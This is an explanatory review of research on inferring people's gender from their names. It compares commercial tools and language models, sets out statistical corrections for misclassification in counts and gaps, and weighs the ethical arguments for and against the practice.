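Alexopoulos and colleagues found that whether ChatGPT labeled a name depended heavily on how they asked. Their first request explained that the labels would help research on discrimination, and it allowed the answer "Unknown". ChatGPT gave that answer for 52% of the athletes whose names they tested when it had only a first name, and for 83% when it also had the surname. They then said they were writing to the person and asked which pronouns to use, but ChatGPT often suggested using "they" or asking the person. Finally, they said they had to pick the person up and asked whether to look for a man or a woman, allowing only those two answers, and this got ChatGPT to choose. Since the names were the same, many of the earlier "Unknown" answers were due to the request rather than the ambiguity of the name.

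With the last wording, ChatGPT did slightly better than NamSor when it had the full name and country. Its F1 score for women was 95.6%, compared with 92.8% for NamSor. With first names alone, the two scored almost the same. Both scored about 84% for women from China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Japan.

In *What Is the Performance of ChatGPT in Determining the Gender of Individuals*, Sebo (2024) tested whether ChatGPT would give the same answers twice. He entered the names of the 6,131 Swiss physicians from his earlier test, 500 at a time, and ran the full list twice with each of two versions. ChatGPT-3.5 made 75 errors in the first round and 83 in the second, while ChatGPT-4 made 92 and 91. All four error rates were between 1.2% and 1.5%, slightly lower than those of Gender API and NamSor on the same people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement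 between rounds was 0.98 for ChatGPT-3.5 and above 0.99 for ChatGPT-4.

*Comparative analysis of automatic gender detection from names* repeated one request 20 times for 5,779 names. ChatGPT-3.5 was right about 94.2% of them on average and ChatGPT-4o about 95.7%, and the scores varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points between runs. The wording of the request made more difference, with ChatGPT-3.5 scoring between 93.9% and 96.0% across six versions. The study then compared each model, using its best wording, with the commercial tools. This gave ChatGPT a small advantage because the researchers had picked that wording using the same names. The names and labels could also have been in ChatGPT's training text.

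A model can be consistent and still be wrong. If it labels every Andrea a woman, for example, it will mislabel every Italian man with that name. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for a numerical confidence, it nearly always returned 0.99 and occasionally 0.75, so they could not set a meaningful threshold for flagging doubtful labels.

### Tests of newer models

Yao (2026), in *Large language model-based evaluation of the impact of gender in medical research*, used agreement between answers instead of a confidence score. Yao asked Llama-3.1 8B, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, about each first name in five wordings, and accepted a label only if at least four answers agreed. Yao tested this method on American names, Chinese names in Latin letters and a worldwide list, and averaged the three results.

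| Result | One answer | At least four of five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 23.6% | 10.8% |
| No label | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Correct label | About 71% | About 72% |

Unlike an ordinary threshold, Yao's method can increase the number of correct labels, because four matching answers can replace a single wrong one. But it can't catch errors that the model makes in every wording, and about one name in nine still had the wrong label.

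In November 2026, Pipal and colleagues reported tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on their 10,000 Chinese names. When they repeated the request for 200 names, with the randomness setting at zero, Haiku's label stayed the same for every name and Gemini's for 99.5% of them. On the full list, Gemini answered "Unknown" for 72% of names and Haiku for 92%.

Haiku did no better than Genderize on the names that both labelled, but Gemini did better. On the 2,308 names that Gemini and Genderize both labelled, Gemini's answer matched the majority gender for 88% and Genderize's for 81%. But Gemini recognised only 41% of the names held mostly by women, compared with 62% for Genderize.

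The models did much better on a sample of political scientists, most of whom had Western names. A research assistant had labeled the authors' gender from their public profiles, and every model matched those labels for at least 97% of the authors it classified. Genderize did equally well, but Haiku also labeled 45 authors whom Genderize could not.

Smaller models differ more from one another. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, LLaMA-3-8B scored 88% on user names and Mistral-7B scored 80%. The reference labels were mostly people's guesses from the same names, so these scores are circular in the way described earlier.

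Pipal and colleagues warn that companies can update or withdraw the models they host, which may prevent other researchers from reproducing the labels. Researchers can avoid this by using a model stored on their own computer. In a related test of race classification, Pipal and colleagues ran one such model, Qwen 2.5, twice on 2,000 names, and it gave identical answers.

### Offering "neutral" as a third answer

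You, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Binary Gender Labels*, tested whether models could recognise names that both girls and boys receive. They used birth records from the United States, France and the Canadian province of Alberta. They classed a name as neutral in a given year if girls and boys each made up at least 10% of the babies who received it, and as female or male if at least 85% were of one sex. They then drew equal numbers of female, male and neutral names for each year, and asked each model to choose between the three labels. These are the shares of American names that the models labelled correctly from the name alone:

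| Model | Male names | Female names | Neutral names | All names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 97% | 16% | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 95% | 95% | 13% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 92% | 94% | 30% | 72% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 65% | 86% | 53% | 68% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 6% | 99.7% | 36% |

Llama 2 labelled almost every name neutral, so its near-perfect score on neutral names doesn't show that it could recognise them. Its overall score was barely above the 33% it would have got by labelling every name neutral. You et al. suspect that its developers' efforts to make its answers inclusive caused this tendency. The other models mostly made the opposite error and chose a gender for neutral names. They did even worse on French neutral names, where GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Haiku each labelled between 7% and 14% correctly.

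BERT, an older and much smaller language model, was right for 91% of the American neutral names and 88% of all the names. But You and colleagues had trained it on 78,480 examples labelled by their own rule, so it could learn where the cut-off lay. The other models had only a description of a neutral name as one "not predominantly associated with any single gender". A name given to 880 girls and 120 boys is predominantly a girls' name in ordinary English, but the published rules overlap, so it meets both the 10% test for a neutral name and the 85% test for a female one. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from how neutral names were defined.

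Giving the models five labelled examples generally helped. On names whose classification had changed over the years, GPT-3.5's score for neutral names rose from 32% to 44%. Adding the birth year usually made the results worse, and Claude 3 Haiku's score on the main set of American neutral names fell from 30% to 7%. Unlike Blevins and Mullen's program, a language model has no table of birth years, and its training data may include few texts that connect a name's gender with a particular year.

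The overall scores are a poor guide to performance on a normal list of people, because a third of the test names were gender-neutral and few people have such names. The models are also from 2024 or earlier.

Some researchers let the model answer "unknown" instead of "neutral". *Exploring the Role of Women in Hugging Face Organizations* (2025), a study of a platform for sharing AI models, added this option so that its model would not have to choose between male and female. "Unknown" can cover rare names as well as the neutral names that parents give to both boys and girls.

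### Gender that nobody asked for

In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether models add or change a person's gender when nobody asks about it. They had 100 people write 640 short texts about someone identified by a name, job, title or family word. One text asks for Leslie's new address and uses no pronouns. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each text once as journalism and once as humour. The researchers counted an error if the new version added a "he" or "she" that the original didn't support, or changed the person's gender.

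When the original text used "he" or "she", fewer than 5% of the rewrites got the gender wrong. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered one, though less often for names and jobs than for titles and family words. If the name or description was neutral, the models used "he" more often than "she". But that result combines names like Leslie with phrases like "healthcare worker", and only 30 of the texts had a unisex name and no pronouns, so it is weak evidence about names alone.

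Other models lean towards "she" in some tasks. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) had models continue sentences such as "My friend is a doctor", using 80 jobs, half male-dominated and half female-dominated. Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" 72% of the time and "he" 26%. These sentences contain no names, so the result shows only which pronoun the model tends to use without one.

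Assumptions about couples can outweigh the gender a name suggests. One of Kotek and colleagues' texts describes Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband". Eli is usually a man's name, but GPT-4o's version refers to "her husband". The model was not asked for Eli's gender, and may have applied the old assumption that anyone with a husband is a woman.

Translation can make it hard to avoid choosing a person's gender. *FairTranslate* (2025) explains that French nouns for people often indicate gender, and that articles, adjectives and pronouns have to agree with them. "Kim is a new student" normally becomes either "Kim est un nouvel étudiant" or "Kim est une nouvelle étudiante". If the English text contains nothing else about Kim, the name may be the software's only clue. Persian has no gendered pronouns, so translating it into English involves a similar choice between "he" and "she".

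### When a name seems to contradict stated pronouns

People can state their pronouns so that a model doesn't have to guess, but models don't always use them. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) gives the example of Dennis, whose pronouns are "xe" and "xem", two of the newer alternatives to "he", "she" and "they". A model might correctly write "xe" in one sentence and "he" in the next. The researchers checked 2,400 passages by hand and counted any such lapse as misgendering. They put passages without pronouns in a separate category.

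Shan and colleagues measured how consistently 22 models kept to the pronouns in a prompt. The prompts used "he", "she", "they" and eight newer sets of pronouns, with women's names, men's names, unisex names and descriptions. Averaged over all the pronouns, Claude 4 Sonnet was right 75% of the time and GPT-4o 73%, compared with 22% for the much older GPT-2. Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored poorly, but mainly because almost half of its answers contained no pronouns.

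These averages don't show how often the name caused the error. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) notes that the newer pronouns are rare in training data, so a model might get "xe" wrong whatever the person is called. A better test would state "she" for both Dennis and Mary and compare the errors. Kotek and colleagues left out combinations like "Dennis" with "she" because their writers found them confusing. Their figure of under 5% therefore doesn't cover a woman called Dennis, who may be at greater risk of misgendering than most people.

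Using "they" for everyone would avoid unsupported guesses but would not suit everyone. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025), which covers 42 languages and dialects, counts neutral language as misgendering when the software already has a person's gendered pronouns.

### Why audits use lists of gendered names

A model's reply can depend on a person's apparent gender without containing any gendered words. For example, a model might recommend a lower salary for Mary than for John. Nobody could see this from one reply, so researchers audit models by sending the same request many times and changing only the name.

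In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo attached 25 common women's names and 25 common men's names to each of 120 real, anonymous CVs. They asked language models whether to hire each candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what salary to offer. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, but most of them offered women slightly less money. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

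The usual objection to name-based classification, that it misclassifies real people, mostly doesn't apply here because the candidates are fictional. The researchers want to know how the model responds to the names, so the model only has to associate each name with women or men. Gerszberg and colleagues chose common names for this reason, expecting them to appear often in the training text.

A name can also suggest a person's age and race. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five small models which of two names best fitted a sentence. The models tended to prefer women's names, popular names, names typical of people born in the 1980s rather than the 2010s, and names that Americans associate with white people. If the women's names on a list were older or more common than the men's, an audit could mistake one of these other preferences for a gender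 bias. To reduce this risk, Bhetwal and colleagues compared women's and men's names from the same decade. They also randomized the order of the two names, because the models were 2.5 to 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second.

Gerszberg and colleagues also tested 25 unisex names, adding "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" after each so that the name stayed the same while the stated gender changed. Most models still offered women lower pay, which suggests that the pay gap was not just a reaction to particular names. But for two models the gap was about twice as large as with gendered names, possibly because pronouns on a CV make gender more noticeable or suggest something else about the candidate.

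An audit based on common American names is weak evidence of how a model treats women whose names it can't classify by gender. A model that treats two romanised Chinese names alike may have failed to associate either with a gender, and could still treat the candidates differently when given their pronouns.

### When the model supplies the names

The method is weaker when researchers have to label names they did not choose. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, the researchers asked four models to suggest names for people with particular jobs, fields of study, sports or favourite colours. They made each of 96 requests 100 times in Persian and 100 times in English, then used Genderize and NamSor to label the names by gender. The tools disagreed on 13.2% of the Persian names, mostly rare, archaic or new ones, and on 3.5% of the English names.

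The researchers settled these disagreements with Iran's official name repository, which matched Genderize's label about three-quarters of the time. This could not correct names that both tools had mislabelled. In the manual check of 200 Persian names described earlier, Genderize mislabelled about 5% and NamSor about 14%. Subtracting each tool's errors on the disputed names suggests that both tools mislabelled about 2% to 4% of all the names. This estimate is rough because the check was small.

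Errors of this size are unlikely to explain the study's most extreme results, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash suggesting no women's names for Persian speakers in engineering or business. Smaller differences between the languages are less certain because the labels are less reliable in Persian. The study concludes that gender disparities are greater in Persian, but its index of how far names depart from an even split was higher in English for three of the four models.

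## How the errors distort counts and policies

When a tool labels some women as men and some men as women, the two kinds of error partly cancel out in the total. The remaining error depends on both error rates and on the mix of people in the group. The same tool can therefore undercount women in one profession and overcount them in another.

The examples below use Gender API's error rates from the marathon study by Sebo and colleagues. Among the runners that Gender API labelled, it misclassified 12.1% of the women as men and 4.7% of the men as women.

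### One tool, two directions of error

The table applies these rates to groups of 1,000 people.

| Women in the group | Women labelled as women | Men labelled as women | Share of women the tool reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 440 | 23 | 46% |
| 280 | 246 | 34 | 28% |
| 100 | 88 | 42 | 13% |
| 0 | 0 | 47 | 5% |

Gender API mislabels 12.1% of women and 4.7% of men. In a group of 900 men and 100 women, that means about 42 men labelled as women and 12 women labelled as men, so almost a third of the people labelled as women are men. The tool overcounts women when they make up less than about 28% of a group, or 4.7/(4.7 + 12.1), and undercounts them above that share. The census count of same-sex spouses included many opposite-sex couples for the same reason, since a low error rate in a much larger group still produces many errors.

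Errors of this size could change whether an organisation appears to meet a target. Suppose a research funder wants at least 15% of its engineering grants to go to women. The funder would reach that target by this tool's count when women were receiving only 12.4%. A company whose staff is 41% women would appear to miss a 40% target, because the tool would report 38.8%.

The tool also understates change. If the share of women in a profession rose from 10% to 50%, the reported share would rise from 13% to 46%, an increase about a sixth smaller than the real one.

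### Correcting the total

Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards from the reported share. Let *p* be the actual share of women, *r* the reported share, *a* the share of women labelled as men and *b* the share of men labelled as women. The people labelled as women are the correctly labelled women plus the mislabelled men:

*r* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

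*p* = (*r* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

For a reported share of 13%, this is (13.0 − 4.7)/(100 − 12.1 − 4.7), or 8.3/83.2, which gives the correct 10%.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces this formula back to at least 1966. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, as in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021).

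The formula can give impossible answers. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the result is negative whenever the reported share is below the false-positive rate. Here that rate is 4.7%, so a reported share of 3% would become −2%. The reported share can fall below the false-positive rate by chance in a short list, or because the error rates don't apply to the people on it.

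The correction also magnifies random variation in the reported share, especially when the tool is less accurate. A one-point change in *r* changes the corrected share by 1.2 points with the marathon error rates, and by 2.3 points with the error rates that Lockhart and colleagues found for Chinese scholars (43% for women and 13% for men).

### When the error rates come from other people

The correction works only if *a* and *b* are the same in the target population as in the test that produced them. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) explain in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that the women in the test and target populations must have the same mix of names, and so must the men, although the share of women can differ. They add that this condition is hard to meet or check in practice.

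The marathon results show how badly a correction can fail when it applies the whole sample's error rates to each group. Most of Gender API's errors for Asian runners were women labelled as men, so it underestimated the share of women in that group by 8.6 percentage points. Its total error rate for Asian runners was 18.6%. If half of them were women, it mislabelled roughly 27% of the women and 10% of the men. The table shows the result of correcting two groups, each half women, with the rates for the whole marathon sample. It assumes that the errors for European runners fall equally on women and men.

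| Names in the group | Reported share of women | "Corrected" share |
|---|---|---|
| European | 50% | 54% |
| Asian | 41% | 44% |

The correction adds an error to one count that was already right and removes only a third of the error in the other. Separate rates for each region would work better. Sebo and colleagues encourage researchers with international data to check their results region by region.

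A change in the mix of names can also look like a change in the share of women. Suppose women always make up half of a journal's authors, but the authors go from all European to half European and half Asian. The reported share of women would fall from 50% to 46%.

### Leaving out people without a label

Many studies drop the people a tool can't label and report the share of women among the rest. This is harmless only if women make up the same share of both groups.

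West and colleagues assigned a gender to 73.3% of the JSTOR authorships with full first names. They left out the 24.3% with unlisted names and the 2.4% with ambiguous ones. Women accounted for 21.9% of the authorships assigned a gender. Almost a quarter of all authorships had only initials, so the 21.9% figure is based on about 57% of the 3.6 million authorships in the data.

The share of women would be 16% if all the unlabelled full names belonged to men, and 43% if they all belonged to women. Including the authorships with initials widens the range to 13–55%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the labels alone can't narrow the range. The missing names and the initials could change the share far more than the ambiguous names, which would raise it from 21.9% to only 24.4% even if they all belonged to women.

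West and colleagues suspect that their figure is slightly too low, because androgynous names belong more often to women and some women may have used initials to avoid discrimination. They also warn that part of the apparent growth in women's authorship since the 1960s may come from authors switching from initials to full names, which made women easier to identify.

A second study of the same data, *Men Set Their Own Cites High* (King, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2017), shows that the unlabelled authors differ from the labelled ones. It counted how often authors cited their own earlier papers, and its totals give 0.43 self-citations per authorship for men, 0.27 for women and 0.29 for people without a label. If the unlabelled people were a random draw from the same mix of men and women, their rate would be about 0.39. The low rate doesn't prove that most of them were women, because authors from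 abroad, for example, may have published their earlier work in journals that JSTOR doesn't hold.

That study's main finding is more robust than its count of women. Among labelled authors, men cited themselves 56% more often than women did. The gap would be 41% if all the unlabelled authors were men and 50% if they were all women. A mixed group could narrow the gap further, but only if the unlabelled women cited themselves much more than the unlabelled men.

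King and colleagues argue for leaving names unlabelled because adding lists from other countries, or coding names by hand, might introduce more bias. Later tests weaken that argument, since Van Buskirk and colleagues labelled more people, and got more of the labels right, by combining many sources than by using American baby names alone.

Some researchers test their results by raising the threshold. When Kwiek raised Genderize's threshold from 90% to 99%, the share of women among the most cited scientists rose only from 20.7% to 20.9%. Nearly all labels at the higher threshold are correct, so this is good evidence that wrong labels did little to distort the total. The test does not cover the 38% of scientists who had no label at that threshold, and Kwiek does not treat them as missing at random.

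### Adding up probabilities

Adding up each person's probability of being a woman given their name, instead of labelling each person, keeps people with ambiguous names in the total. The total is accurate when each name's share of women is the same in the target population as in the table that supplies the probabilities.

That condition usually fails when the share of women differs. To continue the example, suppose the tool's two labels are the only evidence available. In a population that is half women, 94.9% of the people labelled as women are women, and so are 11.2% of the people labelled as men. A researcher could use these two percentages as probabilities:

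1. In another group that is half women, 463 of 1,000 people are labelled as women and 537 as men. The probabilities add up to 500 women, which is correct.
2. In a group with 100 women, 130 people are labelled as women and 870 as men. The probabilities add up to about 221 women, or 22%.

For the second group, counting labels gives 13% women, and adding up probabilities is much less accurate. The probabilities are still based on the assumption that half of the people are women, and most of the excess comes from counting 11.2% of the 870 people labelled as men as if they were women. A real table has a separate percentage for each name and would distort the total somewhat less, but in the same direction.

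The correction formula and the summed probabilities therefore suit different situations. When a profession has fewer women but they have the same mix of names as women elsewhere, the formula gives the right count and summing the probabilities doesn't. Summing does work for a town with unusually many people called Leslie, provided 77% of them are women as elsewhere, though the formula may give the wrong count there.

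González and colleagues also tested a method that uses the first estimate to recalculate each person's probability, adds up the new probabilities and repeats the process until the total settles. In the example, the estimate falls from 22% to 14%, then 12% and 11%, approaching the correct 10%. But this method also relies on women and men having the same mixes of names as in the original population. González and colleagues found no method that handled every kind of difference they simulated.

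### Correction factors for whole countries

Thelwall and Mas-Bleda combined labels with summed probabilities in their study of first authors. They set their threshold for labels at 90% because they worried about errors in fields with few women. They note that if a tool were right about 70% of women and 70% of men, a field with 10 women among 100 researchers would appear to be 34% women.

Their strict threshold created a different bias, because in some countries one gender's names are easier to identify. They illustrate their remedy with an imaginary Iran with 30 articles, ten each by authors called Sava (90% female), Rafat (50%) and Sayed (0%). The threshold leaves ten women and ten men and discards every Rafat. Adding up the probabilities gives 9 + 5 + 0 = 14 women and 16 men. To correct the counts, the researchers multiply the number of labelled women in every field by 14/10 and the number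 of labelled men by 16/10.

The shares below, calculated from their counts, show how much the factors change the results.

| Country | Women among labelled first authors | Women after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 37% | 37% |
| United States | 33% | 35% |
| Japan | 12% | 17% |
| South Korea | 7% | 22% |
| China | 17% | 37% |

The correction factors make almost no difference in Italy, where most names are clearly gendered. In China, each labelled woman counts as 15 women and each labelled man as about five men. The corrected figure for China, 37%, is probably closer to the truth than 17%, but it is much less certain than the Italian figure. Because most authors in China had names that failed the threshold, it depends mainly on the share of women among web profiles with those names. If women are rarer among Chinese scientists than among people with web profiles, 37% is too high.

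Thelwall and Mas-Bleda overstate their method when they say the factors ensure that ambiguous names don't affect their estimates for each country. The percentages must be accurate, and each labelled woman must also represent the same number of unlabelled women in every field. In a Chinese engineering department with few women, most people with shared names will be men, but the factor still counts each labelled woman as 15.

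### Gaps between women and men

Wrong labels also distort comparisons. Suppose women in a profession earn 80 on average and men earn 100, and that mislabelled people earn the same on average as others of their gender. The marathon error rates would shrink the apparent pay gap from 20 to about 17 in a group that is half women, and to 13 in a group that is 10% women, where a larger share of the people labelled as women would be men.

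Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, found this effect in real data. They had the names, incomes and recorded genders of 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers from 1920, and trained a simple program on 2,000 Scandinavian names to guess the taxpayers' genders. When it labelled someone a woman, it was right 97.6% of the time, but it labelled 32.8% of the women as men. Women earned about 56% less than men according to the recorded genders, but 51% less according to the program's labels, because the lower-paid women it had labelled as men pulled down the average for men.

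Inferred labels can also exaggerate a gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and the rest are group B. The approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. If an auditor labels all residents by their neighbourhood's majority, the gap appears to be 100 points. Labelling people by name would exaggerate the gap in the same way if a recruiter rejected everyone whose name is usually a woman's, including the men.

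Using probabilities as weights avoids this exaggeration. Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted gap is right in a large enough sample if the probabilities are correct and gender makes no further difference to the outcome once the name is known. The last condition may hold when a recruiter sees only names. It fails for pay if a woman called Leslie earns less than a man called Leslie, and the weighted gap is then too small.

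Missing labels add a separate bias. Pipal and colleagues measured it for race, using North Carolina voters whose self-reported race was known. White voters were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Claude Haiku's labels overstated the gap by 6.0 years. The people it left unlabelled accounted for 4.4 years of that error, because the Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" were older than average. The correction formula can't remove this bias, because the error depends on age as well as race. The same could happen with gender if, for instance, older women were more likely to publish under initials.

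### Checking a random sample

The safest correction uses error rates measured in a sample of the same people being studied. Johansen and colleagues checked the recorded gender of 326 randomly chosen taxpayers, about 10% of the total, and used the program's errors in that sample to correct the result for everyone. The estimated pay gap returned to 56%, with a margin of error 36% narrower than if they had used the 326 people alone.

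For a simple count, the method requires only subtraction. Suppose a list of 10,000 people is 10% women, but the tool labels 13% as women. A researcher asks 500 people chosen at random from the list for their gender and finds that 50 are women, while the tool labelled 65 as women. The tool's count is 3 percentage points too high in the sample, so the researcher subtracts 3 points from the 13% for the whole list and gets 10%. This estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 points if the researcher used only the 500 answers.

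This correction works however inaccurate the tool is, though a poor tool adds little precision. The sample has to be random, which is hard to achieve when people can decline to answer. For example, most of the scholars whom Lockhart and colleagues contacted did not take part in their survey. If women were more likely than men to reply, the corrected total would also be biased.

### Statements about whom a paper cites

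Errors in counts can affect people when someone acts on those counts. Some scientists now publish a citation diversity statement, which reports the gender balance of the authors they cite. Those who follow a common template look up the first names of each reference's first and last authors in a database.

*The Legibility Gap* compares 216 papers that had such statements with 432 that didn't, matched on journal, broad field, region, number of authors and the first author's apparent gender. Women's names made up 30.8% of those cited in papers with statements and 23.8% in the others. After further adjustments, the difference was 7.1 percentage points. The share of men's names was about the same in both groups, but the share of names of unclear gender was 8.6 points lower in papers with statements. In these papers, the share of cited authors with English names was also 6.1 points higher, and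 the share with Chinese names was 3.2 points lower.

Suppose a paper cites 25 people with women's names, 55 with men's names and 20 with unclear names. Replacing five of the people with unclear names with five women called Mary raises the reported share of women from 25% to 30%. But if the five people removed were Chinese women, the actual number of women stays the same.

But the researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show that the statements caused the difference. Scientists who choose to write a statement may already have cited more women, or may work on topics where more of the researchers have English names. The match on field was broad, and the two groups differed in other ways. Papers with statements had about 81 references each in the data, compared with 54 for the others. A better test would compare each paper's reference list before and after its authors calculated the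 gender balance.

The data also can't show how many of the people with unclear names were women. The researchers write that women with such names are cited less in these papers, but they found this only for women and men with such names combined.

### Two experiments on choosing scholars

The same team recruited 2,250 people for two experiments to test cause and effect. In the first, 750 Americans chose scholars for a real Facebook advertisement. Each saw 30 profiles (24 men and 6 women) from three Western countries (Britain, Italy and Germany) and three Eastern ones (China, South Korea and Thailand). Each profile listed a first name in Latin letters, a field, research interests, a university and job titles, but included no photograph or pronouns.

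After the participants had picked six scholars, the researchers told a random half of the participants what percentage of their picks were women. The others received only information unrelated to gender. Everyone then picked a seventh scholar.

The second experiment recruited 1,500 people from China, South Korea, Italy and Germany, of whom 1,443 finished. Participants chose from 24 scholars, including one woman from each of the four countries.

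| Seventh pick | Without gender feedback | With gender feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Western woman, first experiment | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| Eastern woman, first experiment | 8.2% | 10.8% |
| Western woman, second experiment | 7.8% | 21.4% |
| Eastern woman, second experiment | About 9% | About 10% |

Because the researchers assigned the feedback at random, it almost certainly caused the rise for Western women. The changes for Eastern women were not statistically significant, although the results are compatible with a rise of up to about 7 points in the first experiment and 5 in the second. In both experiments, feedback helped Western women significantly more than Eastern women. It did not reduce the selection of Eastern women, so the experiments support the claim that such policies fail to benefit these women, but not the claim that they make them worse off.

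It is less certain why the feedback helped Western women more than Eastern women. A preference for scholars from familiar cultures doesn't fit the results well, because participants from China and South Korea also chose more Western women after the feedback (17.7%, up from 7.8%) and hardly more Eastern women (9.0%, up from 8.1%). The feedback also didn't make participants in any of the four countries especially likely to choose a woman from their own country. A general preference for Western scholars doesn't fit well either, because participants who received no feedback chose Western and Eastern women at similar rates.

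The researchers conclude that the effect of feedback depends on whether a name in Latin letters shows that its owner is a woman. This is the most likely explanation, but they didn't test it directly. The Western and Eastern scholars also differed in their universities and research interests, which participants could see and might have weighed differently once they were looking for a woman. Adding "she" or "he" to some of the same profiles at random would test the explanation. If it is right, feedback should help Eastern women about as much as Western women when their profiles include pronouns.

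## Whether gender should be inferred from names at all

Some critics would object to name-based classification even if it made hardly any errors, because they think nobody should assign a person a gender without asking. Defenders answer that without it, researchers would know much less about inequality between women and men.

Defenders and critics of inferring gender from names overlap in their views and practice. Van Buskirk and colleagues, who defend the method as a reliable part of research, want future studies to rely more on pronouns, surveys and other information that people give about themselves. Mihaljević, Tullney and colleagues (2019), who criticise the method in *Reflections on Gender Analyses of Bibliographic Corpora*, call labelling people an infringement of their autonomy. They were reflecting on their own work, including a study in which they had inferred the gender of about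 150,000 mathematicians from their names.

### The case for inference

The argument for using names has three premises:

1. Nobody can remedy an inequality between women and men without first measuring it.
2. Records of people's self-reported gender are often missing.
3. The errors that come from using names instead are small, or researchers can correct them.

The study of mathematicians illustrates the value of measurement. It found that women left academia at a higher rate than men and published less often in prestigious journals. Mihaljević and colleagues worry that someone could use a finding that women publish less to justify having few women among professors. But people could misuse the same finding if it came from self-reports, so the risk is a reason to interpret gender statistics carefully, whatever their source.

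Counting by name also has limits in explaining an inequality. The publication records couldn't show whether women submitted fewer papers to top journals or editors rejected more of their papers. The team therefore surveyed scientists around the world, and the preliminary answers suggested that women and men submitted to such journals about equally often.

Van Buskirk and colleagues say that inferring gender from names when records lack it has made possible hundreds of studies that would otherwise have been infeasible, on subjects from jury bias and home ownership to the effect of Covid-19 on women scientists. A critic could reply that gender is often missing only because nobody asked, and Lockhart and colleagues did find email addresses for almost 140,000 authors. The objection is fair for living people whom researchers can reach, but not for the dead or for co-authors whose papers give contact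 details only for the head of the laboratory.

The claim that errors are small has some support. Van Buskirk and colleagues estimated that 73.2% of the language-technology researchers in one test were men, compared with 72.7% according to the reference labels. The estimate became less accurate, rising to 74.5%, when they kept only people with common, strongly gendered names, because 85% of the men had such names but only 78% of the women.

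However, the reference labels came partly from lists of names, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. A researcher with a new list also still has to ask some of the people on it, although using names reduces how many.

### The case against inference

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. Each person is the authority on their own gender.
2. A name shows only what other people expected that gender to be.
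3. Labelling someone wrongly can wrong or harm them.
4. The errors fall mainly on predictable groups.

If each person is the authority on their own gender, better software doesn't resolve the objection to inferring it from names. Mihaljević and colleagues argue that any judgement by a third party, whether a program or a human, denies that gender identity is subjective. A defender of the practice can reply that the label doesn't describe identity. Van Buskirk and colleagues, for example, treat it as a record of how a society genders a name, and a study of officially recorded sex doesn't depend on identity either. This reply works only if researchers word their results to match, for example by writing "authors with women's names" instead of "women authors", which makes a claim about the people rather than their names.

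Gautam and colleagues repeat the sociologist Weitman's 1981 advice to use names to draw conclusions about the people who give them, not the people who have them. A rise in neutral names, for instance, is evidence about parents. Parents' expectations about gender are usually right; nearly everyone called Mary, for example, is a woman. But they are least reliable for people who don't conform to them, and a tool's accuracy for people called Mary doesn't help those people. In one survey that Gautam and colleagues cite, half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names had picked a gender-neutral one.

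The premise about mislabelling combines two claims, that it harms people and that it wrongs them. Harming people means setting back their interests, but a person can wrong a friend without harming them, for example by reading their diary without the friend ever finding out. A defender of inferring gender from names might say that a label does neither if a researcher uses it to calculate a percentage and then deletes it.

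Researchers don't always delete their labels, though. For a 2012 study, Vogel and Jurafsky published a list of language-technology researchers with a gender label for each name. Others, including Van Buskirk and colleagues, have since reused the list. Gautam and colleagues write that such datasets misgender some scientists and deadname others, meaning they use names those people have given up. Some of these scientists have spoken publicly about the harm.

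Lockhart and colleagues add that even labels that are never shown to anyone may reinforce the belief that gender is binary, fixed and knowable at a glance. That is plausible, but a survey that offers only "man" and "woman" could have the same effect, so the problem is at least partly the choice of categories.

Nobody seriously disputes that inferring gender from names misclassifies some groups more than others, with non-binary people and Chinese women among the worst affected. The best argument for doing it anyway is that refusing to count also harms some groups more than others, because women lose evidence of discrimination. Gautam and colleagues reply that misrepresenting people who are already marginalised is not "acceptable collateral damage", even in the name of fairness. Their reply is most convincing when the people who are misclassified don't benefit from the count. For example, a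 count with only two labels can't show how journals treat non-binary authors, even though it might show that they favour men.

### What is known about the harm

Lockhart and colleagues and Mihaljević and colleagues both report that people find misgendering by a machine more harmful than misgendering by a person. Both rely on a 2018 study by Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, who interviewed 13 transgender people about software that infers gender from features such as faces and voices. The interviews are good evidence that some people strongly object to such software, but they can't show how common the reaction is or whether people feel the same about a label based on a name.

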